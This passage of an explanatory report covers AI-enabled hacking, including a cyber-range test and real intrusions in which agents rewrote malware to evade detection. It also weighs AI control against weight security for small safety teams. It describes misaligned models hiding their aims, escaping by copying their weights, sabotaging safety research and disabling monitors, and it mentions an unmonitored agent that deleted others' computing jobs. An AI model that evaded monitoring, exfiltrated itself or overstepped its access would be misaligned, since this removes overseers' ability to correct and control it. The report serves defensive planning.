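| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold out for much longer.

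Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- No person or AI was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. This is probably the most important condition, because 15 hours of experiments would give an alert security team many chances to notice.
- A badly configured router let the models pretend to be inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines. They were in roughly the position of a hacker who has already tricked an employee into letting them in.
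- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, for technical reasons.
- The machines lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards.

The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The result therefore overstates the danger from ordinary customers, but it is the right test of what someone who had stolen the weights could do.

Real attacks could be easier in other ways, because Zero Energy was small and new, with no forgotten old software and no employees to deceive. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human hacker, and it thought better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could each improve the results.

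GPT-6 Astra did fail at the hardest challenges in another test, in which the security company Irregular had it look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the top category, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14 percent of the easy challenges, 17 percent of the hard ones and none of the Elite ones.

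OpenAI considers a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI agrees that its results support this rating for both Astra models. The results fit the second condition well. One simulated network is much weaker evidence about "many" real critical systems, and Irregular's Elite results suggest that the models still cannot hack some of them.

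### Break-ins with real victims

Attackers are already doing damage with weaker models. Every hacking case in the September threat report involved a Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus model, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. The attackers ranged from state spies to one person working alone.

A Russian-speaking espionage group used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The group stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from an authority in North Africa.

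Criminals whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another break-in, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search for flaws around the clock. One of its automated searches, aimed at network equipment, found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing election campaigns. The activist used stolen access keys for the whole operation, so other customers paid for it.

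Anthropic says that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people. That is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can rerun the attacks without AI agents, and ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before it had them. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases and could report only those it caught on its own service.

If Anthropic is right, meeting one of RAND's security levels protects a company less than it used to. RAND sorted attackers by their staff, time and money, on the assumption that these largely determine skill. A gang that can rent expert help for a few hundred dollars may be able to use methods that RAND expected only from states. A company would then need stronger measures than RAND's SL3 measures to stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

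Some criminals also try to gain access to AI models. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It obtained an AI vendor's access keys, but every attempt to reach the model failed.

### Findings worth stealing

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The announcement gave thieves a new reason to want these models. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there.

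The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. The American government adopted those standards to withstand quantum computers, and they use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to them by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They have not said which algorithms are weak, how the models found the flaws, or exactly when they found them. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the companies' statement does not make clear whether the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve mathematics, which Bitcoin uses to prove that an owner has authorised a payment.

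The American government has sent mixed signals about how serious this is. On 2 December, three federal bodies including the NSA said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA separately warned of a significant threat the same day. Both statements could be true if only a few very capable organisations can use the weaknesses at present, though neither notice gives enough detail to tell.

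A spy agency that stole the findings might be able to read protected messages until their owners changed systems. Stealing the model could be even more useful to the agency, because the model might find the same weaknesses again and then look for others. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but they have not described the changes.

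Secrecy will probably not protect the findings for long. Two companies reached them independently within months of each other, and they note in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". If a Chinese developer is about to make the same discovery, stealing it saves only a little time. Keeping the findings secret is still useful if banks and governments use that time to replace their cryptography.

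### An invented calculation

A simple formula can show which protection matters for which attackers. The number of extra successful attacks per year equals the number of would-be attackers, multiplied by the share who get an unguarded model, multiplied by how much the model raises each one's chance of success. The numbers below are invented, so only the comparisons between them are meaningful.

Suppose 10,000 amateurs a year want to carry out a serious hack. Five percent of them find a working jailbreak, none can steal weights, and an unguarded model adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success. The result is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 extra successful attacks. Suppose there are also 20 strong groups. Each has a 30 percent chance of jailbreaking the model and a separate 30 percent chance of stealing it, so 51 percent get an unguarded model. Having one adds 10 percentage points to their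 chance of success, which results in about 1 extra successful attack.

| What changes | Extra attacks by amateurs | Extra attacks by strong groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 1.02 |
| Better safeguards: jailbreaks work for 1% of amateurs and 20% of strong groups | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Better security: a strong group's chance of theft falls to 5% | 5.0 | 0.67 |
| Better safeguards and better security | 1.0 | 0.48 |
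| Half as many would-be attackers | 2.5 | 0.51 |
| Better-defended targets: half the added chance of success | 2.5 | 0.51 |

Misuse safeguards help most against amateurs, who can't steal the model's weights. Against strong groups, neither safeguards nor security achieves much alone, because a group that can't steal the weights can try to get past the safeguards, and vice versa. Policing might well halve the number of amateurs, but it won't stop a foreign intelligence service. Defending potential targets better helps against both amateurs and strong groups.

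Counting attacks understates the danger from strong groups. At the start, they succeed only a fifth as often as amateurs, but if each of their attacks does a hundred times as much damage, they cause about 20 times as much total harm. A developer that cares mainly about the worst attacks would then gain more from better security than from better safeguards.

Theft can also help amateurs if the thief publishes the weights. All 10,000 would then have a model without safeguards, and the number of extra attacks would rise to 100 a year. If the chance of this is 3 percent a year, it adds an average of 3 attacks, which is fewer than the 5 from jailbreaks at the start but more than the 1 that remains after the safeguards improve. If an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared five months later anyway, the leak adds only five months of extra attacks, and the average falls to about 1.25.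 Good safeguards therefore make theft a larger share of the remaining risk, even the risk from amateurs who could never steal a model themselves.

For biology, suppose that 50 people a year would seriously try to cause an outbreak, and 4 percent of them get an unguarded model. If the model adds 0.1 percentage points to each person's chance of success, it causes one extra outbreak every 500 years on average. If it adds 2 percentage points, it causes one every 25 years. If it adds 2 percentage points and someone publishes the weights, so that all 50 people have the model, it causes one a year.

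In this example, the answer varies twentyfold depending on the added chance of success, which no trial has measured for current models. Active Site's trial is the best evidence so far, but it tested models from mid-2025, and completing its tasks is not the same as causing an outbreak. An outbreak could kill millions of people, while most companies recover from being hacked. A developer that is unsure whether the added chance is closer to 0.1 or 2 percentage points therefore has a strong reason to keep a wide margin in biology.

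## Whether a small safety team should put state hackers or misaligned models first

Only a company's executives can decide to build an SL5 data centre or postpone a release. If they are in a hurry and care little about safety, the people who do care may be a few employees with a small budget and not much influence. They can't work on everything, so they have to decide whether to start with state hackers, who might steal the company's models, or with the models themselves, which might be misaligned.

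Safety teams are small even at companies that talk a lot about safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted about 373 safety staff at four laboratories, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI had two or three.

### Ten worried employees

Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, has written about what such a team could do. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, distinguishes four regimes, or levels of support that a developer might give to work on misaligned models:

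- **Safety case.** The developer is so cautious that the total risk would be minimal if every developer did the same. Shlegeris takes this to mean less than a 1 percent chance that its models escape in their first year of use, and less than 5 percent even if they try hard to get past its safety measures.
- **Rushed reasonable developer.** The developer takes the danger seriously but is in too much of a hurry to be careful.
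- **Rushed unreasonable developer.** The developer is bad at putting safety measures in place and unwilling to make much effort.
- **Existential war.** The developer is fighting an enemy and thinks defeat would be as bad as AI takeover, in which misaligned models seize control from people. It therefore accepts much greater risks.

Shlegeris thinks competition will probably keep developers out of the first regime. His essay focuses on one version of the third, in which ten people at the company are seriously worried about misaligned models and hardly anyone else is. As in many start-ups, employees can begin projects without asking many people first. But the ten have so little influence that they can continue only while the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them.

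Any safety measure the team introduces must therefore use few resources and add very little work for anyone else. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having about 3 percent of the company's computing power, and colleagues will get rid of a measure that slows them down. The team can still build something complicated if nobody else has to deal with it.

With these resources, the ten could collect concrete evidence of danger to win more support, add safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape, or do alignment research. Their best choice depends partly on other companies. If several careless companies are about equally advanced, Shlegeris thinks the ten should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company, since people elsewhere can do research that benefits everyone. If one careless company is far ahead, he suggests that more responsible companies behind it might do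 safety research that the leader can adopt.

### Plans A to D

Ryan Greenblatt's conversations with Shlegeris shaped many of the essay's ideas. His later *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks possible futures by how much political will there is to reduce the danger, and so by how much time people have for safety work. Plan D covers this situation, in which a small team works inside a company that gives it little support. In Plan E, almost nobody is working on the problem.

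AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Greenblatt co-wrote, uses the same letters and recommends Plan A. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, collects its authors' estimates. The time in this table comes from Greenblatt's earlier scale, and the two percentages come from the newer work:

| Plan | What happens | Time for safety work | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
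|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries agree to slow down and check one another | 10 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US government secures a lead, in *AI 2040*, by sabotaging China's programme | 1–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C | The leading company spends its lead on safety | 2–9 months | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with a little safety work | Little or none | 25% | 25–50% |

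The chances of avoiding takeover are estimates by one author, Eli Lifland, who says he is not confident in the exact figures. The last column gives the range across five authors, all of whom consider Plan D the most likely. They disagree much more about how dangerous it is. Greenblatt puts the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D at 55 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at 10 percent.

In 2025 Greenblatt estimated the risk of takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, about 45 percent under Plan D, where a company has a small safety team, and 75 percent under Plan E, where it does almost no safety work. The difference between Plans D and E supports Shlegeris's view that ten people are far better than none. But a company that tolerates such a team is probably more careful in other ways too, so the team may account for only part of the 30-point difference.

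These are informed guesses by people who work closely together, so their agreement that Plan D is likely adds little to any one author's opinion. The estimates also don't show what a small team should do first, because they cover the danger of misaligned models taking over without separating out how much theft contributes to it.

### What a strong safety case would need

In early 2025 Greenblatt also estimated how likely companies were to reach the cautious end of Shlegeris's scale by making high-assurance safety cases. These are structured arguments, open to outside checking, that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He suggested limiting the chance of such a catastrophe to 0.25 percent over the company's whole lifetime. He thought companies had less than a 20 percent chance of making such safety cases if, within four years, they built AI that beats top human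 experts at virtually all mental work.

Security was one obstacle, because he thought such a case would very probably require at least SL5, and that no company was likely to reach SL5 within four years, especially without a crippling loss of productivity. He thought a foreign state that stole a model might raise the danger above the limit, though it would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Nearly two years later, his forecast about security looks sound. The companies may not even have reached SL3, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, close to the end of his four years.

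The other obstacle was that a misaligned model might hide its aims. Greenblatt thought there was about a 15 percent chance that all the evidence would look favourable, and even then he would see a 3 percent chance that the model was secretly working against its developer. The company would need to cut that risk to about a twelfth to reach 0.25 percent. He hoped control could achieve much of that reduction, but thought there was a 40 percent chance that even a tenfold reduction would be infeasible at a cost the company could bear. He put that chance at 25 percent for a fourfold reduction.

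So control probably can't meet a very high standard in time either, and Greenblatt's figures assume a much larger effort than ten people could make. A small team has to choose the work that reduces the danger most, knowing that a lot of danger will remain.

### Why this points to control first

Control broadly means limiting what a model can do, recording what it does, checking the records and being able to stop it. Shlegeris says that many control techniques, though not all, let one team take on most of the complexity, and that this has made him more excited about research on them. He also says that the need for safety measures that work on a small budget is an important reason for Redwood's control research. Greenblatt says that SL5 is very hard to reach and would slow a company down badly.

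One can infer from these essays that a small team should put control ahead of state-proof security, though neither Shlegeris nor Ladish says so. State-proof security fails both of Shlegeris's tests. By Ladish's guess it would take a third of a company's budget, and it would change how everyone works. Ten people with little influence could not impose any of that, but they could build a system that reads records of what the company's AI agents have done and alerts the team to anything suspicious.

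Unfinished work is also more useful in control than in security, at least against models that are not very good at hiding. A monitor that covers half of a company's agents may catch some bad behaviour, and the team can extend it later. But a half-finished SL5 system may do almost nothing against a determined state, which can use whichever route is still open.

A further reason, also inferred, is that other people at the company are probably working on security already, since the company has a commercial reason to guard its weights. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and related work in 2026, and ten more would have made little difference. At a careless company, a team of ten might be the only people looking for signs of misalignment.

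This argument shows only that a small team should not start with SL5, because it compares the most ambitious kind of security with fairly modest control. A team could also choose modest security, such as deleting forgotten copies of the weights, which takes little work and bothers almost nobody.

### What control leaves exposed

Control protects people only from the copies of a model that the developer runs. If the model is misaligned, a stolen copy could be as dangerous as an escaped one. As the developer's control improves, copies it doesn't run account for a larger share of the remaining danger.

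An intruder could also disable the monitoring that the team has built, without stealing anything. A team that puts all its effort into control therefore relies on others to keep intruders away from its own systems.

Stopping weaker thieves helps even if states can still steal the weights, because fewer people could then run a dangerous model carelessly or publish it. A former OpenAI employee, commenting on *Ten people on the inside*, said better security was the clearest example of a safety policy they wished the company would adopt, though that was not why they left.

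Better monitoring can't bring back weights that someone has already stolen or a model that has already copied itself out of the company, so the choice depends on which loss is more likely to come first. That varies by company. A developer whose models are too weak to escape but good enough to attract thieves should worry about theft first. One that already lets thousands of agents work unsupervised on its own code may have less time to prepare for misalignment.

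### Measures that stop both thieves and models

A misaligned model that wants to escape has much the same task as a thief. It has to reach the weights, move a very large file past the network's limits and avoid being noticed. Some measures therefore help against both:

| Measure | Against a thief | Against a misaligned model | Extra work for colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove access to the weights from people and AI agents that don't need it | Leaves fewer accounts to steal and fewer people to bribe | Leaves the model fewer ways to reach its own weights | Some have to ask for access again |
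| Log every use of the weights and every action by an AI agent | May reveal a theft in progress | May reveal repeated attempts to get round a restriction | Almost none if the logging is automatic |
| Limit how much data can leave the network | Slows copying and makes it easier to notice | Slows escape in the same way | None until somebody reaches the limit |
| Find and delete spare copies of the weights | Removes poorly guarded targets | Removes copies the model could use | A few questions about which copies people still need |

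Logging is probably the best place to start, because it passes both of Shlegeris's tests and is useful even to executives who care only about stolen secrets or wasted computing power. When an unmonitored agent at Anthropic deleted other people's computing jobs, a full log might not have stopped it but could have shown what it was trying to do. The logs also need protection, because a complete record of a company's research would be valuable to a spy.

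Some defenses address only one of the two threats, such as vetting employees to guard against bribed engineers or monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of misalignment. Limits on outgoing data also wouldn't stop a model from doing serious harm inside the company, for instance by secretly sabotaging safety research.

### Objections about friction and computing power

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, made the most important objection to Shlegeris's essay in its comments. He thinks there are "approximately zero" useful measures that make nobody's work harder. He expects outsiders to underestimate how complicated large companies' systems are and how many constraints they operate under. Another commenter explained that engineers move on to the next task once something just about works, so any change must be useful enough to justify the risk of breaking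 it.

Shah made one partial exception, for monitoring that checks internal AI systems' actions after the fact. He expected this to make some people's work only slightly harder, especially if the team combined it with analyses the company wanted anyway. Another commenter similarly suggested safety measures that improve the main product, such as ones that catch jailbreaks.

Someone replied that Shah was generalising too much from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Shah acknowledged that he might be, but guessed that most employees at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree that information flows badly by default in any fast-moving company with more than 1,000 people. A small team could spend weeks just finding out which other teams are running risky models.

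If Shah is right, a small team can do less than Shlegeris hoped, but security against state hackers looks even worse as a first project, because it creates far more friction than monitoring does. Shah's objection matters more for the choice between control and modest security. A control measure that blocks an agent until a person approves its next step would annoy the people waiting for the result, while an alarm on the weights might not annoy anyone, because few people ever open them.

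The 3 percent figure was also disputed. A commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise it explained that ten people out of about 1,000 researchers would be entitled to 1 percent by headcount. The commenter thought they might get more because some of their projects would also make sense for other purposes, such as monitoring how staff use AI or training a model to give forecasts and advice. Shah started from the same 1 percent but estimated 0.3 percent, reasoning that safety teams use less computing power than teams that build new models and that the company would consider their work less useful. For an unusually well-chosen ten, he would go up to about 1 percent.

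If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, an invented figure, 3 percent is $300 million and 0.3 percent is $30 million. A careless company seems unlikely to give ten people $300 million a year for work it doesn't value. One commenter thought 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its former superalignment team, a promise the company did not keep. Hamamoto reports that Plan D in *AI 2040* requires at least 1 percent of resources for safety and that anything less counts as Plan E. If computing power is a fair measure of resources, a company giving 0.3 percent would fall under Plan E.

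Shah does not consider this dispute decisive, because he thinks a team can do useful safety work with 0.3 percent. The team would have to be selective, perhaps checking only the agents with the most access. Limited computing power is also a better reason to choose security measures that need almost none, such as deleting old copies of the weights, than to choose SL5.

Other commenters doubted that the team would keep its place in the company. Executives might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. Or AI might automate so much of the work that a few trusted people could build the most dangerous models in secret, leaving the ten with nothing to monitor. The company might also block research that made it look dangerous. Several commenters thought that the choice of people mattered a great deal and that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would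 probably achieve little. One person accepted in a reply that at least some of the ten would need political skills that few AI safety researchers have.

Shlegeris has said that misalignment now looks to him like a problem that about 40 known measures could greatly reduce, none of them apparently very hard. But he expects companies to have the time or appetite for far fewer of them than he once expected. A small team therefore needs to know which few measures to attempt first.

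### A break-even calculation

One way to choose is to estimate how much risk each project removes per staff-year, which is one person's work for a year. The numbers in this example are invented. A team of ten has ten staff-years over the next year. A misaligned model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe from inside the company. A state has a 40 percent chance of stealing the model, a weaker group has a 10 percent chance, and one theft in ten leads to a catastrophe. Theft therefore adds 4 percentage points of catastrophe risk from states and 1 from weaker groups.

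The team is considering three projects:

- **Control.** Eight staff-years of work would remove a quarter of the risk from inside the company, or 2.5 points. There is an 80 percent chance that the company keeps the new measures, so the project removes 2 points on average, or 0.25 per staff-year.
- **Cheap security.** Two staff-years would halve the weaker groups' chance of theft and lower the state's chance from 40 to 37 percent. That would remove 0.8 points. With the same 80 percent chance that the measures last, the average is 0.64 points, or 0.32 per staff-year.
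- **A campaign for state-proof security.** Ten people can't build SL5, but they could spend eight staff-years planning it and trying to persuade the executives. SL5 would remove 90 percent of the risk from theft, or 4.5 points. If the campaign raises the chance of getting it in time by only 2 percentage points, it removes 0.09 points on average, or about 0.01 per staff-year.

Control removes about 22 times as much risk per staff-year as the campaign. To match it, the campaign would have to raise the chance of SL5 by 44 percentage points. Low-effort security removes slightly more risk per staff-year than control and takes only two staff-years, so the team can do both.

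The next table changes one assumption at a time. The figures are percentage points of risk removed per staff-year:

| What changes | Control | Cheap security | Campaign for state-proof security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| The risk from inside the company is 2%, not 10% | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| The company keeps control measures only 10% of the time | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
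| The security staff had a 75% chance of doing the cheap work anyway | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Every theft leads to a catastrophe | 0.25 | 3.20 | 0.11 |
| The campaign raises the chance of SL5 by 50 points | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The campaign ranks below control mainly because the team has so little influence over the company. Even if every theft led to a catastrophe, the campaign would still remove less risk per staff-year than control. It would remove more only if the team could greatly influence what the company does. That could happen if a government were about to pay for SL5 sites, as Nevo proposes, and the company needed people to prepare for the move.

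The choice between control and low-effort security is much closer. Control comes first if there is more than about a 22 percent chance that the security staff would do the low-effort work without help. At a company with a large and competent security team, the chance is probably higher than that, so the team of ten should leave the work to them and concentrate on control. At a company with hardly any security staff, the ten should probably spend a few weeks securing the weights first. Shah's objection could also be a reason to put low-effort security first, if control measures annoy people and security measures don't.

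A measure that reduces both risks can rank above projects that look better when only one risk is counted. Suppose better logging takes two staff-years and removes 0.4 points of risk from misaligned models and another 0.4 from theft, after allowing for the chance that the company drops it. Counting only misaligned models, it removes 0.2 points per staff-year and ranks behind the control project. Counting both risks, it removes 0.4 points per staff-year and ranks ahead of all three projects under the starting assumptions.
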